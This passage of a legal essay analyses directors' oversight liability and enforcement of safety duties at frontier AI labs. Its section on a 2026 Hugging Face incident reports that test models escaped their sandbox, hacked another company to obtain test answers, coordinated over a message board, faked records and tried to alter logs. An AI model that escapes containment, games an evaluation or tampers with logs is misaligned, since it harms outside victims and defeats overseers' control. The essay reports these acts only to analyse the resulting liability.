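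In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Pension funds sued again. Morgan Zurn, who had decided the earlier case and by then had joined the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the new one in August (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn, 2026). She found that Boeing's board now discussed safety at every meeting and that its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

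The plaintiffs filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from reports to the board. Zurn agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She held that a red flag must suggest that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious trouble, concern the kind of trouble that later occurred, and be clear enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. According to one report to the directors, employees were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and efforts to fix this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." She treated even this as a yellow flag, because management was working on the problem.

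The plaintiffs also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn held that monthly targets are business decisions, and she cited the times Boeing had postponed them as evidence of good faith. A court would probably treat a lab's launch schedule the same way. Directors who had sometimes delayed a model after a bad test result would be in a strong position even if they had rushed the one that caused the harm.

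In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley conclude that boards should have clear committee mandates, channels for raising problems, and records of follow-up. Their firm represented Boeing, but the advice fits the opinion. The first lawsuit did make Boeing's board regularly consider safety, but the missing bolts make it harder to say how much safer the airplanes became.

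### Business risk and legal risk

Most of the surviving claims involved food, drugs or aircraft, which regulators supervise closely. SolarWinds, a maker of network software, suffered a catastrophic failure in an area with fewer legal requirements, and its directors won. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid malicious code in one of the company's updates in 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers received it, including federal agencies. The complaint alleged that the company had used the password "solarwinds123" and that the full board heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became known.

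The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, and the committees' poor performance did not amount to bad faith. The plaintiffs also could not show that the directors had allowed SolarWinds to break the law. The judge reasoned that, without a legal obligation, how much effort to put into stopping criminals is a business risk decision for the board.

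Zurn relied on the same distinction and quoted an earlier opinion: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors may choose a dangerous strategy, as in the Citigroup case, but they may not knowingly break the law. A judge can therefore enforce legal compliance without deciding how much risk was sensible. Plaintiffs in the most extreme oversight cases allege that directors chose to break the law for profit. In the Massey Energy case (2011), which followed a coal mine explosion that killed 29 people, the plaintiffs alleged that a dominant chief executive had flouted mine safety laws to save money. Zurn noted that Boeing's conduct was far from what those plaintiffs alleged.

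The distinction is less firm than the quotation suggests. The SolarWinds judge wrote that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that he could imagine an extreme case that would. Some opinions Zurn cited require a legal violation, while others also accept warnings that the company is headed for a "corporate trauma." A stockholder worried about a lab's models would argue for the broader standard, since a model can be extremely dangerous even when no law is broken, but that argument is unlikely to succeed under the existing cases.

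Contracts and settlements with regulators can strengthen a claim against directors and officers. Walmart made an agreement with the US Drug Enforcement Administration in 2011 and was later accused of violating it, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers and Directors* (2023). The company paid $3.1 billion to settle opioid lawsuits, and a suit against its directors and officers survived a motion to dismiss. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California might matter in the same way, because a director who knowingly let the company breach them could hardly defend that as a choice about business risk.

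Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Meson treats almost any corporate decision to deploy or build AI as a "Caremark event," which overstates what the courts have held. He argues more persuasively that the duty grows with the importance of the risk and that directors do not need to understand how a language model works. A lab whose charter names safe AI could not plausibly call safety peripheral, but it could still argue that the risk was a business risk.

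Bafus and colleagues see a precedent in a lawsuit over a huge data breach at the hotel company Marriott. The judge dismissed the suit in 2021 but wrote that corporate governance "must evolve to address" cybersecurity risks as the law on them advances. AI safety law has since begun to advance too.

### The duty of executives

Officers have an oversight duty of their own. In the McDonald's case (2023), stockholders alleged that the company's global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers must monitor the areas they are responsible for and report serious warnings upward. A plaintiff must still prove that the officer acted in bad faith.

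A lab's head of safety would be an obvious defendant if they knew that a model kept escaping its test environment and told nobody. The head of sales would normally have no duty to monitor containment, although any executive who came across an especially alarming warning might have to pass it on.

Claims under this wider duty can still be dismissed before trial. In the second Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against 13 officers without examining each officer's conduct. She had found that most of the directors faced no substantial likelihood of liability, so the board could decide whether the company should sue its officers.

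### Safety laws that bind frontier labs

A lab's safety choices become matters of legal compliance when a statute governs them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act regulate those choices in different ways.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Status in December 2026 | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
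| RAISE Act | Similar framework and disclosures; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Duties apply to new models since August 2, 2025; the European Commission can fine since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

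None of these laws requires a lab to get a license before releasing a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have made the release decision itself a question of legal compliance, but amendments later removed it.

SB 53 lets a lab write its own rules and requires the lab to follow them. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as an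 attack with a biological weapon.

Suppose the example lab's published framework had promised to finish all safety testing before any release. Launching early would then violate SB 53. The fine would be at most $1 million, while the early launch was worth $1.9 billion on average to stockholders, so a board that cared only about money would launch and pay the fine. Under Delaware law, however, directors who knowingly approved an illegal release for profit would be acting in bad faith, and neither the business judgment rule nor the exculpation clause would protect them. A stockholder seeking damages would still have to connect the missing tests to the accident.

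The directors could avoid the problem by changing the framework first. SB 53 requires a lab that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't forbid the change. A lab can also write its framework in general terms that are difficult to violate, or put its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a framework for the California law that is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. So the statute mainly punishes a lab for departing from its own rules without first changing them, and a well-advised board can usually avoid that.

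SB 53's rules on employee reports may matter more in an oversight claim. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law, and must share those reports at least every quarter with all officers and directors except those the report accuses. Plaintiffs in the cases above struggled to prove that warnings had reached the board, but SB 53 requires the lab to deliver them. A director who received several reports that containment was failing, and never asked what management was doing about it, would look much more like the Clovis directors than Boeing's in 2024.

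The EU law comes closer to regulating how much safety work a lab must do. It could affect the safety cut, which might leave the example lab unable to test its models adequately. At a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. But a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks doesn't specify how much reduction is enough, and no statute requires the lab to spend 20%, or any other share, on safety. Zurn wrote that courts do not find bad faith in directors who honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and directors can easily believe that when the duty is vague. The stockholder's best evidence would be a warning from the lab's own lawyers that the cut would breach the duty.

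### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their refusals and placed them in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) published this account on July 21. One of the models was the released GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

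The attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attacker accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that it found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

The important question for an oversight claim is how much warning OpenAI had. A letter from Representative Casar's office, drawing on later investigation reports, dates the first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary to May 26. It says the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that testing continued. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, wrote that one team had noticed agents exchanging messages in May but had not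 understood their significance. OpenAI later rebuilt a service that the agents had crashed, which erased their message board.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, goes further, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape, failed to follow its own policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's July account credits its own security team with finding the activity, but California alleges that the company says it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded to the suit by calling the problem one that "every major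 AI lab" faces.

A stockholder using the first form of the claim would have to allege that OpenAI's board made no good-faith effort to monitor the risk. That looks difficult, because OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee whose public task is to advise the board on critical safety decisions. A narrower and better argument would be that the committee had no system for monitoring the risk that materialized, because it reviewed models only before release and never heard about experiments inside the company. The stockholder would need minutes and agendas to show this. Even then, directors have wide discretion in designing a monitoring system, and a judge might consider the gap a mistake rather than a deliberate failure.

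The second form requires evidence that the warnings reached directors. Security alerts that only engineers saw are not enough, and a team that failed to understand what it saw was at worst negligent. The plaintiff would have to allege that the committee learned of the escape in May or the alerts in June and July, understood that agents might attack other companies, and consciously let testing continue. Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in September when it had told the committee about the breaches, and a stockholder's case may depend on the answer. Alleging that directors "ignored or missed" warnings, to use California's phrase, would not be enough, because only a director who ignored a warning could have acted in bad faith.

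The stockholder would also have to identify which law the directors let OpenAI break. OpenAI's own systems broke into another company, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of someone else's crime, so it is harder to describe this matter as pure business risk. However, computer crime laws generally require intent, and nobody has shown that OpenAI intended the break-in. The stockholder could instead rely on SB 53 if OpenAI failed to follow the framework it published under that law. California's allegation about internal policies would help only if those policies were part of the framework.

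It is also unclear whether the incident met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which OpenAI would have had to report. Nobody died, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is an exception for deception during a test designed to provoke it. Casar's office wrote that investigators found agents faking records and trying to alter logs. The test in this incident was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so a plaintiff could argue that the exception doesn't apply.

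A claim over a second incident would be stronger, because OpenAI's directors now know that models can escape and attack strangers. OpenAI says it has tightened its controls and brought in outside investigators, and that it regularly briefs the committee. If so, its board is in a similar position to Boeing's board after Boeing's reforms, and a plaintiff would have to show that the directors knew the fixes were failing and did nothing. Directors who ignored specific warnings about their own lab would not be excused because other labs have the same problem.

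By early December, no stockholder appeared to have brought a derivative suit over the incident. A public interest law group had sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), but not as a stockholder. Delaware's Department of Justice had served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

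Stockholders of other technology companies have sued over AI, mostly where lawsuits or existing statutes already gave them a legal violation to cite. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, described an April suit at Adobe that followed copyright litigation, and covered a similar suit against Microsoft's directors and officers in June. A November complaint accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about misleading the public and unlawfully using creative works, images and voiceprints to train AI, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Those plaintiffs can cite what they call a "tidal wave of litigation" as the warning and the cost of fighting it as the harm. A stockholder who thinks a lab is testing dangerous models carelessly would usually have to find both the warning and the harm inside the company.

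## Who may sue and what evidence they can obtain

A stockholder looking for that warning faces a circular problem. A lab must hand over its emails and memos in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the two sides exchange documents. But in a Delaware suit against directors, discovery normally starts only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case, and to get that far the stockholder already needs specific facts about what the directors knew. Many safety decisions would never reach a judge for this reason, and others would not because the people who object to them have no right to sue.

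### Whose claim it is

A reckless release that destroys a lab's value injures the lab itself, so the claim belongs to the lab, and its board decides whether to pursue it. A stockholder can take over the claim in a derivative suit only by meeting several conditions.

Under section 327 of Delaware's corporation law, the stockholder must have owned stock when the directors made the decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock in the November IPO therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over the company's decision in February to drop a central promise from its safety policy. The section sets no minimum holding, as Open Casebook notes, so one share is enough. The stockholder must also normally keep the stock until the case ends. If another company buys a lab for cash while a suit is pending, the plaintiff usually loses the right to continue the suit.

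Next, the stockholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Few stockholders ask, because doing so concedes that the board is fit to decide, and if the directors refuse, the court reviews their refusal under the business judgment rule. The court would then defer to a lab's directors twice, first on the release and then on the decision not to sue over it.

The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test for futility in a 2021 case about Facebook's directors, *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*. The judge considers the directors one at a time and asks whether each of them:

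- received a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong;
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it; or
- lacks independence from someone who did or does.

Asking the board to sue is futile if at least half of the directors in office when the suit begins fail on any one of these points. The plaintiff must support this with specific facts about each director before getting any discovery.

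Suppose the example lab has nine directors. In the early release, none of them gained personally, and the exculpation clause makes them unlikely to be liable for carelessness. All nine can therefore decide whether the lab should sue, so the plaintiff's case ends. In the affiliate deal, the chief executive plainly fails the test, but the plaintiff must still disqualify four more directors.

The strongest claim on the merits that the early release could produce is that the chief executive hid the safety team's objection from the board. But under the test, the directors are fit to decide whether the lab should sue the chief executive, because they were deceived. They might well decide to sue, or they might prefer to avoid the publicity and negotiate a quiet resignation. A court would probably leave the choice to them, as Zurn did with the claims against Boeing's officers.

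Even a plaintiff who proves futility can lose control of the suit. The board may appoint a committee of independent directors, which can investigate and then ask the court to dismiss the case. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the judge checks the committee's independence and the quality of its work, and may then apply the court's own business judgment, but only to whether the lawsuit should continue. Delaware judges almost never apply their own business judgment in other settings.

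### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 of the Delaware Code also requires plaintiffs suing to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need only own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

While the example lab is private, 2% of it costs $10 billion. Only a founder, a very large fund or a business partner is likely to own that much, and few people with $10 billion in a lab want it to slow down. Once the lab lists its shares, the threshold falls to $2 million, or 0.0004% of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could meet it. (The 2% figure matters only at listed companies worth less than $100 million.)

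Anthropic has already moved from the rule for private companies to the rule for public ones. Its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so 22,495 shares, worth about $2 million, would have been enough that day. While OpenAI remains private, plaintiffs would need about $17 billion of its stock at a valuation of $852 billion.

Listing a company's shares does not reduce the other obstacles to a suit. Section 367 expressly preserves section 327 and the court's rules for derivative suits, and the PBC safe harbor still protects an informed, disinterested board. The shares are valued as of the filing date, so an accident that halves the share price doubles the number of shares a plaintiff needs.

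A plaintiff also cannot avoid the ownership threshold by describing the injury as personal. An earlier version of section 367, in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, so a small stockholder could argue that direct suits were exempt. The current text covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action." A small stockholder's better tactic is to plead disloyalty or a failure of oversight, which the owner of a single share can do, and not mention balancing. The lab would answer that a complaint about giving safety too little weight is a balancing claim whatever the plaintiff calls it. Cook did not have to address this in the MPower case, where the plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the common stock.

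Under Section 367, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, probably could not sue the directors for neglecting that mission. The trust's single share gives it no part of the profits, so that share is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. The trust would have to replace the directors instead, which would be quicker than suing them.

Stockholders might also want to sue the trustees, for example if the trustees stopped filling board seats. The trust serves a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue them, so its agreement has to specify who may enforce it. The agreement was still not public in early October, as loops noted, but Anthropic filed it with its S-1 later that month. Sharma reports that outside stockholders need at least 10% of the voting power of the agreement's "Non-Trust Voting Shares" to sue. They must have held it continuously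 for at least a year and must keep it throughout the litigation. The calculation leaves out shares the trustees own and the founders' Class F share. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company also have their own enforcement rights.

If Anthropic's ordinary voting stock were worth $1 trillion, a 10% stake would cost $100 billion, or 50,000 times the stake required for a balancing suit. Amazon and Google could afford that, but their Class N stock has no general votes and so apparently would not count. The one-year rule makes some sense as a defense against a raider who buys stock to attack the trust. But a dispute about a model release may well be over in a month, and the rule prevents investors who first bought in the IPO from qualifying before November 2027.

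A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% of its shares for bringing any derivative suit. Tesla adopted the full 3% within days. Unlike Delaware's threshold, which applies only to balancing claims, the Texas threshold can also block a suit over a conflicted contract.

| Type of suit | Minimum holding | At a $500 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative suit, Delaware | One share | One share |
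| Balancing suit, unlisted Delaware PBC | 2% | $10 billion |
| Balancing suit, listed Delaware PBC | Lesser of 2% and $2 million | $2 million |
| Derivative suit, listed Texas company that adopts the maximum | 3% | $15 billion |
| Suit under terms like those of Anthropic's trust | 10% of the relevant votes, held for a year | $50 billion, if all the stock has equal votes |

If the example lab moved to Texas and adopted the maximum ownership threshold for lawsuits, a stockholder would need $15 billion of stock, instead of one share, to sue over the affiliate deal. The chief executive, with 2%, would not own enough to sue.

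### What records a stockholder can see

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect some company records before they sue if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. To investigate wrongdoing, they need a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which is a lower standard than showing that it probably occurred. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains that disagreement with a board's decision is not a proper purpose. A stockholder who claimed only that the lab released its model too early would fail, while one who cited evidence that directors ignored a containment breach might succeed.

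News reports can supply the credible basis. In March 2026 a divided Delaware Supreme Court upheld an inspection at Paramount, where press reports suggested that the controlling stockholder had blocked a sale of the company to get a better deal for her own stake. The court accepted "sufficiently reliable hearsay" and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that emerged after the demand, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). The stockholder seeking the inspection had relied on 47 news reports. The ruling should help stockholders of AI labs, because the press regularly reports on the labs' internal disputes.

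Since the 2025 amendments, a stockholder who gets this far can inspect fewer records. Delaware judges had gradually extended inspection from minutes and board papers to emails and text messages, some many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). But critics of the amendments can overstate what stockholders lost, since informal materials such as emails were the exception even under the old law, according to Morris James's (2026) summary of a case about the Trade Desk.

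S.B. 21, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), replaced the judges' approach with a closed list of nine kinds of records. The ones useful in a safety dispute are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee.

A stockholder can therefore obtain evaluation results that were given to the directors for a vote, but usually not the raw results behind a summary. At a lab where officers approve releases and brief the board afterward, the company could argue that the briefing papers fall outside the list because the directors took no action. The stockholder would still get the minutes, but these might record only that the board received an update on model safety. It is unclear for the same reason whether the list covers the quarterly employee reports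 that SB 53 requires large labs to share with directors.

A safety team's memo is available if it was in the board's papers for a vote, but not if it went no further than the chief executive. Messages between researchers are not on the list of available records.

There are two exceptions. If a company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which might be emails. The court can also order it to produce other specific records if the stockholder shows a "compelling need" for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are "necessary and essential" to the purpose.

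Wright (2025), in *Moran v. UNation, Inc*, granted records under both exceptions. Robert Moran had been chief executive of UNation, an events platform, and said its chairman had kept even him from seeing detailed financial statements. The decision is a weak guide to a contested case, because the company never sent a lawyer to court and the magistrate had to accept Moran's allegations as true. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) covers a ruling after a trial, which also allowed for some documents beyond the basic list, but the stockholder in that case wanted to value shares. Someone investigating a release would have to prove that a particular memo was essential without having read it. A leak that gave the memo's date, author and subject could make that proof possible.

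The new rules help some safety claims more than others. In the safety-cut case, the stockholder wants to prove that the directors never discussed safety, and a complete set of minutes and board papers that never mentions safety is good evidence of that. The Blue Bell plaintiffs used board records this way. In the concealed-objection case, the proof is in the chief executive's messages, which the stockholder is least likely to get.

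The company can also benefit from an inspection. It may insist that any later complaint incorporate everything it produced, which lets its lawyers quote helpful minutes in a motion to dismiss. If the case survives that motion, ordinary discovery applies, and S.B. 21 does not restrict it.

Directors have much wider access to corporate records than stockholders do. They may examine any records for a purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company has to prove that a purpose is improper. A director appointed by Anthropic's trust could therefore demand the evaluation results and the safety team's messages before a release, while a stockholder might never see them.

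### The people the mission names

Anthropic's charter commits the company to benefiting humanity, but under section 365(b) its users, its employees and the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting that mission. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the mission in court. He described the company's legal form as giving the board "a flexibility, not a mandate." Employees who own stock may sue as stockholders, and at a lab that pays largely in stock a few senior researchers could easily hold $2 million between them. (Attorneys general and, occasionally, donors can enforce charitable duties, and injured people and states have claims outside corporate law.)

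The main argument for excluding everyone else is that a frontier lab affects nearly everyone, in conflicting ways. If the public could enforce the balancing duty, a patient could sue over the withheld model and a biosecurity campaigner could sue over the early release. Directors could not satisfy enforceable duties to both, and the lab would spend a great deal on settlements. Founders would probably respond by choosing an ordinary corporation, which has no balancing duty.

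Another argument is that the public benefit form exists to protect directors who want to do good from their own stockholders, which it can do without giving the public any right to sue. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors had to accept it, even if they had considered him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that pressure.

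The objection is that directors can decline to use this protection. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly." At that point, the stockholders who can enforce the duty gain if directors neglect it, and the people harmed cannot sue to enforce it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain*, goes further, arguing that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, resolve such conflicts in favor of financial interest. The objection doesn't depend on that sweeping claim about motives. Even if labs usually behave well, the duty depends on the directors' goodwill when the only people who can enforce it are likely to oppose it.

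This is a good objection, but it does not justify letting everyone sue. A company could instead name a few suitable enforcers. The model benefit corporation law that many other states have drawn on also excludes the general public, but it lets a company's charter or bylaws give specified people the right to bring an enforcement suit. Section 367 has no such option. Anthropic's trust agreement shows that a lab can create enforcement rights by contract, although Anthropic gave them mostly to insiders and very large investors.

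Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, a safety organization could buy $2 million of its stock and meet the threshold for challenging a future decision. In a derivative suit, the organization would also have to represent the other stockholders fairly and adequately. Anthropic's lawyers would surely argue that a group that bought shares to slow the company down cannot do that. The group could answer that every stockholder bought into a company whose charter requires the balance the group is trying to enforce.

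## Charitable duties and the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A safety group can buy enough Anthropic stock to bring a balancing suit, but the Foundation has no stock to buy. A court reviewing decisions by the Foundation's directors would apply both corporate law and the older law of charitable trusts, which bars people who hold property for a charitable purpose from using it for anything else.

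### What nonprofit directors owe

Nonprofit directors owe duties of care and loyalty, as business directors do, but they owe their loyalty to the purpose in the charter and have no stockholders' interests to weigh against it. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries," under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured that October.

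A charity's beneficiaries generally cannot sue. The state attorney general acts for them, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Protecting their interests therefore falls largely to the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have many other cases. Courts will also hear suits from a few people closely connected to a charity, such as a dissenting director and sometimes a donor.

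Nonprofit directors still get deference. Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code requires a charity's directors to act in good faith, in what they believe are the charity's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, including reasonable inquiry. A director who meets this standard is not personally liable for damages, even for a decision that defeats the charitable purpose, but a court can still order the board to stop. A separate section covers self-dealing.

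Delaware has no separate code for charities and treats them as corporations without stock, under the same general law that governs Meta's old charter and Anthropic's. Their directors can therefore rely on experts under section 141(e) and invoke the business judgment rule. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions any more than a business's. It added that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, and exceed their powers if they put either at identifiable risk.

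### Choosing means and abandoning the purpose

The directors of a cancer charity can fund drug trials instead of screening, and a court will not ask which saves more lives, but they cannot decide that cancer research has enough money and open a theater instead. In cases between these extremes, the result depends on how a judge describes the charity's purpose.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), most trustees of a California college wanted it to teach conventional medicine instead of osteopathy. The majority could argue that the college would still be training doctors. The dissenting trustees argued that the charity existed to teach osteopathy, and the California Supreme Court let them sue.

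A California appeals court was stricter with a charity's board in 1977. Queen of Angels, a Los Angeles hospital corporation, had leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the corporation's charter committed it to running a hospital, and that it could not give this up in favor of clinics. The clinics may well have been the more charitable use of the money, but the directors' judgment about where they could do the most good did not matter because they had no power to make that choice.

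OpenAI's purpose is much broader than running a hospital. Its founding documents committed it to funding AI research, development and distribution for the public's benefit, to seeking to open-source its technology, and to avoiding private gain, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Almost any decision about a model can count as a means of making AGI benefit everyone. A board could release a model early to keep a careful lab ahead, or late to let testers finish. If a charity like the Foundation had made the example lab's decisions about the early release, the safety cut and the withheld model, a court would probably treat all three as choices of means. Abandoning the purpose would require a more blatant act, such as giving control of the business to a buyer with no interest in the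 mission.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own review. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan, and each recorded the terms separately.

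The most unusual term requires directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation, to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues." Under the Group's charter, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest."

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so investors in the Group have no vote on its members. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can demand changes "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board, but he can attend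 all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

Both attorneys general also tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the Group's board within a year of the restructuring. California required that the second of these directors come from the Foundation's existing board. Anyone who sits on both boards must take yearly training in the duties owed to each. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, a month before the deadline, that OpenAI had not named the second director. OpenAI had added two people to both boards, who each run companies that are OpenAI customers.

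California also gets regular meetings with OpenAI and 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission, to weaker rights for its shares, or to a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study a transaction that requires notice. But the Foundation's control lasts only as long as it keeps its special Class N shares, and under the memorandum its own board decides whether to give them up.

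Reactions to the terms were mixed. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still called the restructuring contrary to the mission but described the outcome as a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

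Kolter's 2026 testimony in the Musk trial is some evidence against Weissman's view. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than give formal approval. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were involved or how long they were delayed, and a company may accept a short delay much more readily than the loss of a product worth billions. The committee's members also work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the business.

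### Whether the terms are firmer than balancing

In safety decisions, OpenAI's charter bars directors from considering two of the three interests that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally balance. A judge could therefore find that they had considered a forbidden interest without deciding how much safety is enough. If board minutes showed that OpenAI's directors voted to launch because a six-week delay would cost $2 billion, the minutes would be evidence of a breach, although an ordinary PBC could cite the same minutes as evidence of careful balancing.

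| | Ordinary balancing duty | OpenAI's safety and security terms |
|---|---|---|
| What directors may weigh | Stockholders' money, people affected, the public benefit | The mission only |
| PBC safe harbor | Protects informed, disinterested decisions | Unclear, because the directors may not balance |
| Who can enforce the duty | Stockholders with enough stock | The attorneys general, and possibly stockholders under the charter |
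| Who else can stop a release | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | The Foundation's safety committee |

But the rule governs directors' reasons, and a well-advised board can change the reasons it gives. Directors can also have mission-related reasons to seek profit. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, so a director might honestly believe that a profitable launch would fund later safety research or keep a less careful rival from leading. A judge would struggle to tell that belief from a wish to please investors, and would probably defer to it if the directors were informed.

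The scope of the rule is also uncertain. Releasing a model over the safety team's objection is plainly a safety issue, but cutting the share of computing power given to safety research is less clearly one. OpenAI could describe such a cut as an ordinary allocation of resources, and the directors would then be free to consider profit. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security," although the contract giving the committee its approval right might settle the question.

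An investor might challenge the clause itself as inconsistent with section 365(a). The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter alter the board's usual power to manage the company. The investor could reply that a charter cannot remove a duty that defines the public benefit corporation. No court appears to have decided this, but the clause would probably survive because it covers only one class of decisions and investors knew about it.

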